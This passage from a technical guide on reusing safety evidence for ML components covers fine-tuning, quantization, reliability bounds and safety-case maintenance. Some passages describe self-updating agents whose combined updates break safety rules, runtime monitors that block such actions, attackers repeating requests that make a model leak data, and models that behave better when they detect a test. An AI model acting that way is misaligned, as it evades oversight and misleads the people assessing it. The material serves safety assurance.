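Each of the four health systems had fine-tuned Epic's second version by continuing its training on local data before using it. Wong and colleagues therefore in effect tested four related models, and Emory's result is evidence about Emory's model. The four results could give a fifth hospital some confidence in Epic's fine-tuning procedure, but the hospital would still have to test the model that the procedure produced from its own records.

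The study also can't show how much the fine-tuning helped, because none of the hospitals ran the second version without it and Epic had changed the type of model as well.

Fine-tuning adjusts a model to make fewer errors on new examples, but doesn't by itself preserve abilities those examples don't cover. If the hospital company trained the detection module further on pictures of patients in bed, the module might get worse at detecting crouching adults, a case for which the supplier had measured the miss rate. Likewise, a language model may refuse fewer dangerous requests after further training on harmless text. The supplier's old test results no longer apply after fine-tuning, but the tests are still worth running again.

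Lowering numerical precision is usually a milder change. Suppose a network's weights lie between −1 and 1. Storing each weight in 8 bits allows 256 values about 0.008 apart, so rounding moves a weight by at most 0.004. Storing it in 4 bits allows only 16 values, and the largest error rises to about 0.07. Average accuracy often changes little at 8 bits but tends to drop more at lower precision. The sample declaration in the previous section covers 8-bit weights, so its miss rates would not apply to a 4-bit copy on a cheaper computer.

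Small errors matter most near a threshold. A half-hidden patient who scored 0.61 before rounding might score 0.59 afterwards, and the module would stop reporting that patient. A test set full of clearly visible adults would contain few such cases.

An average score can also barely change while many individual answers do. In Gringras's control test of factual knowledge about AI, map-reduce moved the average score by only 0.8 points, but 30.9% of the individual answers switched between right and wrong. An integrator who receives a fine-tuned or compressed module should therefore compare it with the old one picture by picture. The company can do part of this without labelled pictures by running both versions on a week of hospital video and having people inspect only the frames where the outputs differ. This will find new errors but not those that both versions make.

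### Parts that are safe alone

In a compositional failure, parts that are each safe alone cause harm when they work together. Chip makers see this when one chiplet heats its neighbour, and in an AI agent the parts may be pieces of text.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, studied agents that update their own memory, instructions and tools as they gain experience. In one example, an agent lets members of an authorised group use its bank accounts. One update adds Bob to the group, and another stores the details of a bank account in the agent's memory. Either update alone is harmless, because Bob can use an account only if he is in the group and the agent has the account's details. Together, they give him access to the account. A reviewer who checked each update separately would correctly judge both harmless but miss their combined effect.

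To look for such failures in practice, the researchers gave the agent the same request in four configurations:

1. the original agent;
2. the agent with only the first update;
3. the agent with only the second update;
4. the agent with both updates.

The researchers counted a case as eligible only if the original agent was safe and the agent with each update alone was safe and still did its job. A failure meant that the agent with both updates broke a safety rule it had kept in the other three configurations. The researchers confirmed failures by examining the agent's tool calls and their effects. They used the same language model throughout, and no attacker had written any of the updates.

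| Test environment | Cases run | Eligible cases | Failures with both updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 600 | 157 | 22 (14%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 (18%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |

The researchers also tried three updates at once, which requires eight configurations for each case. They found 18 failures in which the agent was safe with every single update and every pair but unsafe with all three, so an integrator who tested only up to pairs would have missed them. Fifteen of these came from 138 eligible cases in AgentDojo and three from 578 in Agent Security Bench.

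Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these percentages don't estimate how often real products fail. The 600 AgentDojo cases came from 60 variants of one refund calculation and ten pairs of updates, so the 22 failures are far from independent. The 18% in Agent-SafetyBench is two cases out of 11. The study does show that ordinary updates can cause such failures and that testing the parts separately doesn't catch them.

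### A proof with three capabilities

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, shows why no amount of care with the separate parts can rule this out. The proof describes a system by its capabilities and by rules for what they make possible. We repeatedly add whatever the rules allow to the system's capabilities until nothing new appears. The system is safe if the final set contains nothing forbidden.

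The smallest case has three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, and one rule: *u*₁ and *u*₂ together make *f* possible. Only *f* is forbidden. An agent with only *u*₁ or only *u*₂ is safe because it can't apply the rule. If an agent with *u*₁ works with an agent with *u*₂, the rule applies and they reach *f*. In the bank example, *u*₁ is Bob's membership of the group, *u*₂ is the stored account and *f* is Bob's use of the account. If every rule needed only one capability, combining two safe agents would always give a safe result.

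The proof is very short, and Spera notes that logicians and security engineers have long known about the effect. It disproves the claim that safe parts always make a safe whole, but it doesn't show how often the parts of real products have a dangerous rule in common. Spera also examined 900 records of agents using several tools and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more earlier results jointly. Nearly all of these steps could be harmless, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight. Spera works for a company that sells AI systems and has a provisional patent on the method.

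In the same mathematical model, removing a capability from a safe system always leaves it safe, so an integrator who disables one of an approved agent's tools could keep the old approval. This holds only if capabilities do nothing except make further things possible. A laser scanner is also a capability, but removing it from the warehouse truck makes the truck more dangerous.

With a complete list of rules, a computer could quickly work out what any set of capabilities leads to. Such a list may be feasible for tools with precise permissions, but nobody can write one for a neural network that interprets images or free text.

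### Checking combinations during use

Without a list of rules, an integrator could try to test every combination, but the number grows quickly. Suppose an agent has 10 stored memories, 10 instructions and 10 tools. Choosing one item from each of two groups gives 3 × 10 × 10 = 300 pairs, and choosing one from all three gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 triples. That makes 1,300 combinations, or 78,000 runs if each is tested with 60 requests. An eleventh tool adds 10 + 10 + 100 = 120 combinations. With 20 items in each group, the total rises to 9,200. These counts apply only if the agent uses at most one item from each group at a time. If any of the 30 original items could be present or absent, there would be over a billion possible agents.

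An integrator that ships one fixed product has an easier task, because it can test the complete product and ignore combinations it doesn't sell. Its tests must still include requests that make the product use the dangerous parts together. For example, the bank agent would pass any test in which Bob never asked for money. The full number of combinations matters more to a supplier that wants one certificate to cover every possible product, and to the owner of an agent that keeps updating itself.

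Zhang and colleagues propose checking combinations of parts while the agent is running. Their monitor keeps a list of parts that might interact. After each update, it searches for plausible new combinations near the changed part, and a small language model discards the unlikely ones. When all the parts in a listed combination become active for the same action, the monitor checks that action and can block it before it takes effect.

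In the same eligible cases, this reduced failures from 22 to 2, from 2 to 0 and from 19 to 1. The monitor checked between 20% and 34% of the agent's actions and added 20 to 33 seconds to each task. Checking every action left one failure in total but added 81 to 140 seconds.

The results are encouraging but have a major limitation. The monitor judged whether actions were safe using the same criteria the researchers used to score the experiment. A company with a real product won't have such criteria and must write its own rules, which will miss some harmful actions and block some harmless ones. The monitor also can't catch a combination that isn't on its list.

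How well this approach works depends on the product. An agent that issues refunds can wait half a minute before paying, and its owner can state fairly precisely which payments are forbidden. A hospital robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel 30 metres in that time. Even a faster monitor would have nothing to check if the detection module missed a patient, because the module would report nobody. The separate sensor required by the supplier's declaration would have to catch that failure, and the robot's maker would have to test the sensor and the module together.

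## Calculating how much earlier testing counts in a new context

Suppose the hospital company mounts its camera at the same height as the truck's and prepares the images in the same way, so the module should behave as it did before. But the robot will meet a different mix of people. With good enough records, the company can calculate how many of the supplier's old tests count towards its own safety claim.

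### What a clean record shows

In this section, a trial is one encounter between a machine and a person, and the module fails if it never reports the person. Suppose the supplier's trucks had 30,000 encounters without a failure. (All figures for the module are invented.) A module that failed once in 1,000 encounters on average would almost certainly have failed at least once by then, but the failure rate needn't be zero, since a module that failed once in a million would probably have the same record.

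If the module fails in each encounter with probability f, and the encounters are independent, it gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

For small f, the left-hand side is almost exactly e^(−fn). Taking logarithms gives fn = ln 20, which is about 3, so the bound is about 3/n. For 30,000 encounters, that is about 1 in 10,000. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

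Nuclear engineers use the same reasoning. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that the reactor shutdown computer at Sizewell B, a British power station, underwent 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000. At 99% confidence, 5,000 trials without a failure give an upper bound of 4.6/5,000, or 0.00092, which is just below the claimed limit of 0.001.

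IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, sets conditions for this calculation. The trials must be independent, the testers must be able to detect any failure, and the mix of situations in the tests must match the mix in use. A warehouse presents a different mix of situations from a hospital, so the company can't simply quote the 1 in 10,000 figure for hospital use.

### Changing the mix of situations

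An operational profile gives the frequency of each kind of situation in use. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Most customers could ignore such a fault, but one with an unusual operational profile might trigger it every week.

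Let pᵢ be the share of warehouse encounters that belong to situation i, qᵢ its share in the hospital, and fᵢ the module's failure rate in that situation. Then:

old failure rate = Σ pᵢfᵢ

new failure rate = Σ qᵢfᵢ

The supplier's record puts an upper bound of 0.0001 on the warehouse failure rate. It constrains each fᵢ much less, because all the failures might come from one rare situation. But if no familiar situation is more than w times as common in the hospital as in the warehouse, familiar situations contribute at most 0.0001w to the hospital failure rate. A situation that never occurred in the warehouse has pᵢ = 0, so no value of w covers it, and the old record doesn't rule out the module failing there every time.

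Suppose the shares are as follows.

| Person encountered | Share in warehouse | Share in hospital | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult in full view | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Half-hidden adult | 15% | 28% | 1.9 |
| Crouching adult | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| Wheelchair user | 0% | 2% | No limit |

Here w is 2, so the familiar situations contribute at most 2 × 0.0001 = 0.0002. This limit covers the case where the module fails only with crouching adults. Its failure rate with them could then be as high as 0.0001/0.05 = 0.002, and they would contribute 0.10 × 0.002 = 0.0002 in the hospital.

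Wheelchair users need new tests. If the company stages 600 encounters with them and the module never fails, the bound for this group is 3/600 = 0.005. They make up 2% of hospital encounters, so they add at most 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001, which brings the total to 0.0003. Each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10%, and the company can claim the total with 90% confidence.

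Without the old record, the company would need about (ln 10)/0.0003, or roughly 7,700, failure-free encounters in the hospital's own mix to make the same claim. The old record reduces that number by about 7,100.

### A tighter bound from the same tests

Adding the two bounds is more cautious than necessary because it assumes that the module has the worst plausible failure rate both with familiar people and with wheelchair users. A module that bad would have had only a 0.25% chance (5% × 5%) of passing both sets of tests.

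Bishop and Povyakalo avoid this by considering all the tests together. At 95% confidence, they keep any set of failure rates that would give at least a 5% chance of passing every test. If nᵢ is the number of tests in situation i, this is nearly the same as requiring the expected number of failures in the tests, Σ nᵢfᵢ, to be at most 3. The new failure rate is then highest if all 3 expected failures belong to the situation with the fewest tests relative to its new share. The bound is therefore:

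3 × the largest value of qᵢ/nᵢ

The supplier's 30,000 encounters consist of 24,000 with adults in full view, 4,500 with half-hidden adults and 1,500 with crouching adults, and the company has added 600 with wheelchair users. The ratio is largest for crouching adults, at 0.10/1,500, which gives a bound of 0.0002 at 95% confidence. This bound is lower than the 0.0003 and holds with more confidence. Because 15,000 failure-free trials in the hospital's own mix would have given the same bound, about half of the tests are "relevant" in Bishop and Povyakalo's sense. All 1,500 tests with crouching adults count, but the company has more tests of the other situations than it can use.

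The bound can get much worse when a rare situation becomes common. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes, with only 6 tests in the rarest. If each class is as common in use as in the tests, the bound is 0.001. If the rarest class grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of demands, the formula gives 0.051. An exact calculation gives 0.040, which is 40 times the original bound. Adding 300 tests to the rarest class limits the worst increase to a factor of 2.3. Adding 300 to every class prevents any increase, as long as no class's share of demands grows by more than 10 percentage points.

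An engineer who improvised a formula could easily miss this effect. Bishop and Povyakalo tried an earlier published formula, which adds up contributions from all the classes instead of taking the worst. It gave 0.0021 for the changed profile, about a twentieth of the true bound.

A general measure of the difference between two profiles can also mislead. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, compare test scenarios with real driving using the total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, and it runs from 0 for identical profiles to 1 for profiles with nothing in common. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, the distance is only 0.1, yet the bound rises fortyfold.

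For the hospital company, the more useful idea in that paper is to treat the new profile as uncertain. The method estimates the profile from a limited sample and gives a range for the distance instead of one figure. The company could likewise estimate a range for each share. If it watched 200 encounters in a hospital and 4 involved wheelchair users, its best estimate would be 2%, but the true share could plausibly be 5%, so the calculation should use 5%.

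A supplier can also test in advance for customers it doesn't yet have. Suppose it wants to support a bound of 0.0002 for any customer, provided that no situation makes up more than a quarter of that customer's encounters. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula requires 3 × 0.25/0.0002 = 3,750 clean tests in each situation. With 20 situations, the total is 75,000 tests, five times the 15,000 needed for one customer with a known profile. From the sixth customer on, the supplier would have run fewer tests than if it had tested for each customer separately, if the module has the same failure rates in every customer's product.

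### When the failure rates change

All these calculations assume that each fᵢ stays the same and that "failure" means the same thing in both contexts. The robot's camera is 90 centimetres above the floor, lower than any the supplier tested. Suppose that from this height the module misses 1% of half-hidden adults. These misses alone would contribute 0.28 × 0.01 = 0.0028 to the failure rate, 14 times the bound of 0.0002, even though the shares in the table are unchanged.

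When the camera height changes, the table should treat every situation seen from the new height as new. All the old shares then become zero, and none of the 30,000 encounters counts. The company may have good reason to think that a few centimetres don't matter, but it would have to support this by filming the same scenes from both heights. A language model's old results also stop counting when it is given a new scaffold. For example, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold dropped the answer options from the questions.

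Failure rates can also change because the categories are broad. In a warehouse, shelving usually hides the lower half of a person, while in a hospital a curtain or a bed might do so. Both cases count as "half-hidden", but the module may do much worse with one than with the other. Finer categories reduce this problem but leave fewer tests in each. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) goes much further and combines the operational profile with estimates of how often a model gives wrong answers to inputs close to a known one. This method covers small variations of familiar pictures, but it can't make up for a lack of pictures of people behind curtains.

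For conventional software, engineers can adjust a reliability bound according to how often the new use runs each segment of the code, as Bishop does in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*. But a typical detection network performs the same calculations on every image, so counting them wouldn't distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

It is just as easy to change the definition of failure by accident. A module that reports a person two seconds after they come into view counts as a success under the definition used here. That may be soon enough when a truck approaches someone 20 metres away, but not when a patient steps out of a doorway 1.5 metres in front of a robot moving at 1 metre per second. The company would have to recount the old encounters using a stricter definition, which it can do only if the supplier recorded the time of each report.

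Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that lack detail about failures. Their example is a monitor that can either let a self-driving car continue or intervene. In an invented log of 50,000 decisions, it intervenes needlessly twice and fails to intervene twice when it should. A coarser log would show only four failures, without distinguishing the two kinds. Salako and Muhammad found that even cautious use of the coarser log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

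Counting earlier testing also depends on someone noticing the failures. When the monitor makes the car brake, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise from the data recorded beforehand. When the detection module misses a person, its log contains no entry for that person. Unless the supplier compared the log with video or another sensor, the 30,000 encounters may include failures that nobody noticed.

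### Separate records for each situation

The calculations so far need counts for each situation, which suppliers often don't publish. *CUBICS*, from August 2026, describes a way to record them. For each situation, the method counts successes and failures, then estimates the success rate and an uncertainty that shrinks as evidence accumulates. It then weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs. An integrator whose product meets these situations more or less often could keep the estimates and replace the weights, provided that the success rates carry over.

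The researchers tried the method on a network that detects people and vehicles in driving images. These are some of the results for people.

| Conditions | People in the images | Estimated share detected | Uncertainty (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All conditions pooled | 24,650 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

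The pooled figure of 65% is close to the network's detection rate on clear days but far too high for fog at dawn or dusk. A customer who drove 80% of the time on clear days and 20% in such fog should expect the network to detect about 57% of people. This is a rough estimate, because the network detected 5 of the 22 people in fog, and its true rate there could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%.

With so few observations, the starting assumption affects the result. The method in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, which turns 5 out of 22 into 6 out of 24, or 25%. In one extreme case, the test images contained a single truck on a foggy night, and the network missed it. The estimated detection rate of 33% comes almost entirely from the imaginary observations, so the high uncertainty of 0.67 is more informative.

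A robot may be unable to identify its situation with certainty. If it estimates an 80% chance of fog, CUBICS adds 0.8 of an observation to the foggy count and 0.2 to the clear one. But when the researchers deliberately mislabelled clear-day results as foggy, the estimate for fog became too optimistic. A small amount of mislabelled evidence was enough to change the estimate because there was so little real evidence from fog.

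The method treats every missed person alike, although missing someone nearby is far more dangerous than missing someone far away. It also gives old and new observations equal weight, so a recent decline in performance would take a long time to affect the estimates. As with Hawkins's road-sign images, dividing the evidence by many conditions at once leaves few observations for each combination.

### Reuse when the new context seems no worse

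Sometimes an integrator can't divide the evidence by situation but has reason to think the new context is no harder than the old one, for example when the module is moving to a second warehouse with better lighting. In August 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues proposed a way to partly count the earlier evidence in such cases.

The method is a form of Bayesian inference, in which an assessor expresses their beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called a prior, and updates it with test results. Salako and Zhao (2022) point out in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that a full prior requires beliefs about infinitely many ranges of possible failure rates, which hardly anyone can justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs and calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with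 them would give.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply this to a self-driving car that has operated in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer. Their assessor makes three statements before seeing the test results:

- There is an 80% chance that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 winter scenarios.
- There is an 80% chance that it fails in at most 1 in 10,000 summer scenarios.
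- There is a 90% chance that its failure rate in summer is no higher than in winter.

Adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, which supports the third statement, although no formula derives 90% from those two figures. The target is for the car to fail in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the paper gives a confidence of 0.844 that it meets this target with no winter evidence, and about 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. By the paper's calculation, those winter scenarios count as much as about 120 extra summer ones.

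The weight of the winter record depends mainly on the 90% in the third statement and is not set directly. The remaining 10% allows for a car that is excellent in winter and poor in summer, and no amount of winter driving is evidence against that possibility. If the 90% fell to 80%, the remaining 20% could account for the whole 20% chance that the summer rate is above 1 in 10,000, and the winter record would not raise the guaranteed confidence.

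The published figures need recalculating before anyone relies on them. The 0.899 is supposed to be the lowest confidence that the three statements allow, but the prior in this table satisfies all three and gives a lower confidence.

| Probability | Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Every scenario | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Zero | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
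| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 |

With the same 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios, the method gives a confidence of about 0.847. With 10,000 winter scenarios, confidence drops to about 0.755, because a very long failure-free winter record fits best with a car that never fails in winter. The method would need at least one more constraint to rule out this odd result.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the assessment of a replacement system depends on having some tests of it. Suppose an old system is known to fail once in 1,000 demands, and an assessor is 90% sure that its replacement is no worse. Without tests of the replacement, the worst-case expected failure rate is about 0.1, because the remaining 10% doubt allows for a system that always fails. In a similar case, where the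 assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, 1,000 failure-free tests of the new one reduce the worst-case figure to 0.00104, though further failure-free tests could never bring it below 0.001.

The same paper warns that an assessor who is certain the new system is no worse than the old one can still be too optimistic if they use their beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one. In one of the paper's examples, this prior gives an expected failure rate of about 0.00008 after 10,000 tests without a failure, while the conservative method gives 0.00014. If the old system was terrible, the new one might be better but still mediocre, and it takes more tests to rule out a mediocre system than a terrible one.

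Littlewood and colleagues think their results also apply to unchanged software in a new environment that seems no more stressful than the old one. They mention Ariane 5 as a case where the new environment was wrongly believed to be no more stressful. The hospital company couldn't reasonably claim 90% confidence that a hospital is no more stressful than a warehouse, so it would do better to count situations.

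### Correlated trials, rare harms and deliberate attacks

The 3/n bound assumes that the 30,000 encounters are independent, but a warehouse has the same workers every day. Suppose the record comes from 300 people whom the trucks met 100 times each, and the module either always detects a given person or never does. The record then counts as only 300 trials, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Nuclear engineers can reset a protection system between tests so that each test starts from the same state. Resetting the detection module wouldn't help, because the trucks would still meet the same people.

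Salako and Zhao extend conservative Bayesian inference to trials that may be correlated. They find that assuming independence is sometimes harmless and sometimes leads to overly optimistic claims. In some of their scenarios, a record without failures gives less confidence than a record with a few. If each success makes the next more likely, a long run of successes may contain little information, while an isolated failure followed by more successes suggests that the trials are less strongly correlated.

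Testing also can't demonstrate very low failure rates in a reasonable time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that some critical civil aircraft equipment had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the 3/n rule, this would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 34 years with 10,000 machines running continuously. The hospital robot's bound of 0.0002 is far weaker, since a robot that met 500 people a day could miss one every ten days and still be within it. The old tests can therefore support a claim about the module, but the claim that the robot won't seriously injure anyone has to rest largely on its separate sensor, low speed and brakes.

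An operational profile describes people who aren't trying to make the component fail. If one request in a million makes a language model reveal confidential data, ordinary customers may never send it, but an attacker who discovers it can send it repeatedly. The attacker in effect raises that request's share from one in a million to one, so w is a million. Dividing requests into categories doesn't solve this, because the tests measured an average for each category and an attacker can choose the worst request in it. As with smart cards, the finished product needs new attack tests, which a long record of normal use can't replace.

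Some language models may also detect signs of a test, such as an artificial customer name or an account with no history, and follow their rules more carefully than they would in real use. The measured fᵢ would then be the failure rate in tests, and running more tests of the same kind would only measure that rate more precisely. The integrator would need records from real use, starting with tasks where a failure does little harm, and would have to check those records for failures that the model didn't report.

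## Deciding what to keep, repeat or test for the first time

Besides the accuracy tests, the evidence behind the warehouse certificates includes the supplier's and truck maker's training records, attack tests, studies of how workers react to the truck, and tests of the sensor that stops it. The hospital company has to decide what to do with each. *Reuse Methodologies and Validation Techniques* (Kilinc, Devran and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for families of related software products. Engineers may reuse old evidence about dependability if the component's structure and operating assumptions are the same as before. Otherwise, they must redo part or all of the evaluation. An unchanged detection module has the same structure, so whether its old evidence can be reused depends almost entirely on whether the operating assumptions are also the same in the hospital.

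### From a list of differences to a list of tests

The integrator can apply the rule in four steps:

1. List every difference between the old product and the new one, in configuration, requirement and context.
2. For each difference, find the claims in the safety case that it could affect, and then the evidence for those claims.
3. Mark each item of evidence "keep", "repeat" or "new". "Keep" means that the condition for reusing it holds and somebody can show that it does. "Repeat" means running the old test again in the new product. "New" means that no old test covers the point. If nobody can decide between "keep" and "repeat", choose "repeat".
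4. Test the finished product, even if every item says "keep".

A checklist helps with the first step, because people tend to remember only the changes they made on purpose. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) includes one for robots, with entries such as recalibrated sensors, different payloads, network changes and new users. When it reaches the payload entry, the hospital company might remember that a robot full of wet linen takes longer to stop than an empty one. The paper recommends targeted tests after minor changes. A change to the robot's body, its physical powers, the hazards around it or its core behaviour may require a new evaluation of the whole system, according to the paper. Going from a truck to a delivery robot changes at least the body and the hazards.

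In the second step, some differences won't seem to affect any claim. The hospital has polished floors, for example, but the warehouse safety case may never mention reflections. Either reflections don't matter or the assessor never thought of them, and the company should find out which before dismissing the difference. Ariane 5's new flight path was a difference of this kind, and the fourth step is meant to catch others like it.

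### Conditions for each kind of evidence

| Evidence | Keep it if | Otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records of training data and process | The network is the one the records describe | Document the further training |
| File integrity | The file on this machine matches the recorded hash | Reinstall the certified file |
| Formal proof over a stated range of inputs | The network and its arithmetic are the same, and the new inputs lie within the range | Prove the property for the new range, or test it |
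| Accuracy tests | The old tests included the situation, with the same image preparation and definition of a miss | Repeat them for altered situations and write new ones for unfamiliar situations |
| Adversarial testing | The results are recent, and attackers have the same access and as much to gain | Attack the finished product |
| Field experience | The module fails equally often in each situation, and somebody would have noticed past failures | Use the record to choose tests, but don't count it |
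| Human-factors studies | The people, their training, the warning signals and the workload are similar | Run a new study |
| Tests of safeguards around the model | The safeguard, its mounting, and the machine's speed, load and floor are the same | Repeat them in the new product |

Training records remain accurate when the module is reused in another product, and they are useful even when they reveal a gap. If the training pictures included no wheelchairs, the hospital company knows to test the module with wheelchairs first. The file check takes seconds, so it is worth repeating on every machine.

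A proof stays true, but it can become irrelevant when a component is reused in a different product. Suppose the supplier has proved that, for 500 particular warehouse pictures, no brightness change of up to 10% makes the module stop detecting the person. This proof is irrelevant in a hospital because none of those 500 scenes will occur there. A proof that the module never returns more than 100 boxes for any image would still be fully relevant. Both proofs assume particular arithmetic, so neither automatically covers a cheaper computer that rounds numbers differently.

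When deciding whether to repeat adversarial tests, the integrator has to consider who can reach the machine. Only trained staff enter the warehouse, but anyone can walk into a hospital lobby wearing a shirt with a pattern that confuses the network. Human-factors studies can also fail to carry over, because the people around the machine are different. Warehouse workers may have learnt to step aside when the truck beeps, but a patient may be deaf or confused, and a nurse who hears alarms all day may ignore the beep.

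Tests of a safeguard may not carry over to another product, even when the safeguard is an ordinary sensor with a fixed specification. The truck maker tested whether the truck stopped before hitting someone, which also depends on the brakes, the load and the height of the sensor. A scanner 20 centimetres above the floor detects a worker's ankles, but its beam may pass under the overhanging end of a bed.

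### A second warehouse and the hospital

Suppose a company that already uses the certified trucks opens a second warehouse, with the same racks, speed limits, staff training and rule about vests. The new site differs in three ways: it has brighter lamps, a new floor coating, and a loading door that lets in direct sunlight. The lamps give 400 lux, well within the supplier's declared range of 100 to 1,000. The floor coating could affect whether the trucks stop in time, so the company repeats the braking tests. The supplier has no results for direct sunlight, so the company can run new tests by the door or keep the trucks away from it.

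| Evidence | Same truck, second warehouse | Hospital robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training records | Keep | Keep |
| File integrity | Repeat | Repeat |
| Formal proofs | Keep those that cover the new images | Keep those that cover any image |
| Accuracy tests | Keep; new tests only if trucks use the sunlit area | Repeat for adults; new for children, wheelchair users, gowns and blankets |
| Adversarial testing | Keep if recent | Repeat, with new attacks that a visitor could try |
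| Field experience | Keep, with caution | Use only to choose tests |
| Human-factors studies | Keep | New |
| Tests of safeguards | Repeat the braking tests | Repeat all |

If the company fences off the sunlit area, it needs no new accuracy tests, and a short supervised trial would complete the fourth step. The company should be cautious about relying on the field record, because the second building has different workers and the module may consistently miss some of them.

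The hospital company can keep very few of the supplier's test results, but it does get the supplier's test scripts, rules for labelling pictures and list of known failures, which save work even when every test has to run again. It could also change the robot to better match the conditions the supplier tested. A short mast would raise the camera from 90 centimetres to 1.2 metres, the lowest height the supplier tested. The company could then film the same adults with and without vests. If the module detected them equally well, the company would have a reason to keep some of the old results for standing adults. The mast might make it harder to see someone lying on the floor close to the robot, but the company has to test that case anyway.

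### Tracing a change through a safety case

The same procedure works for updates, where the product stays the same and the component changes. The difficulty is finding everything an update affects, a search engineers call change-impact analysis. Safety cases can be long; a preliminary one for monitoring traffic on airport surfaces ran to 200 pages, according to *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024).

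A safety case is often organized as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) proposed tagging each item of evidence with terms such as "braking distance" or "false positive" and storing the items in a database. When something changes, an engineer searches for its tag to list the items to examine.

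Cheng and colleagues give the example of a driverless factory vehicle with camera-based emergency braking that is moved to another shop floor. Its safety case includes the claim that false alarms hurt performance but not safety. That claim assumes that any vehicle behind keeps at least its own braking distance, so it can stop even if the one in front brakes unnecessarily. Cheng and colleagues write the assumption as a formula, which a computer can check with new numbers. In the hospital, a porter with a heavy bed might walk 1 metre behind the robot and need 1.5 metres to stop. The formula's condition would then fail, and the claim that false alarms don't affect safety would be unsupported.

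The method sorts changes into three cases:

- All the evidence is still valid, so the engineers only update the stored values.
- Some evidence has become invalid, but more data or other improvements can restore it.
- The argument no longer fits, and people have to restructure it. This happens, for example, when a network that labels every pixel replaces one that draws boxes, because the two make different kinds of error.

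Cheng and colleagues built a prototype but didn't measure how many affected items a search misses. If nobody tagged an item with "lighting", a search for lighting won't find it. They acknowledge that the argument itself may have gaps and suggest repeating some tests even when all the evidence appears valid.

Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, developed a more formal method for families of products with optional features. It makes two passes through the tree. The first starts at the top, updates each claim that refers to a changed part of the system, and checks whether the reasoning below it is still complete. The second starts with the evidence and labels each item "reuse" if it still supports its claim, "revise" if it doesn't, and "recheck" if the analysis can't determine which. Each claim then receives the worst label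 among its reasoning and the claims below it, with "revise" as the worst and "reuse" as the best, so if one test is labelled "recheck", no claim above it can be labelled "reuse".

The researchers tried the method on a drug infusion pump with five optional features and 20 permitted combinations. The main claim was that the pump stops giving the drug immediately after an alarm. If the maker changes one optional feature, it can use the method to keep the evidence for pumps without that feature, flag only those that have it, and release the unaffected pumps first. The detection module's supplier could use this for its 27 configurations. A change to the 4-bit weights would affect nine of them but not the other 18.

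Murphy and colleagues prove that analysing the whole family at once gives the same labels as analysing each product separately. But the labels are only as reliable as the description of the system. The pump has a model of its states and transitions, but nobody has an equivalent for how the detection network responds to pictures, so the method would label most evidence about the network "recheck". A bigger danger is that the method keeps the evidence for any claim that doesn't refer to a changed model. If the safety case states in plain words that the building is evenly lit, the method could label that claim "reuse" even after the module had moved to a hospital.

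People therefore still have to read the important parts. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), software reruns the checks for claims that take little effort to verify, while engineers review the complex or high-impact ones.

### Version pinning and change notices

An integrator who has a copy of the component can keep using the old version until the new one has passed. The integrator then mainly needs to keep track of copies, so that a robot doesn't come back from repair with last year's software. When the supplier runs the model on its own computers, the integrator can only request a particular version by name (version pinning). How well this works depends on whether the supplier keeps using that name for the same version.

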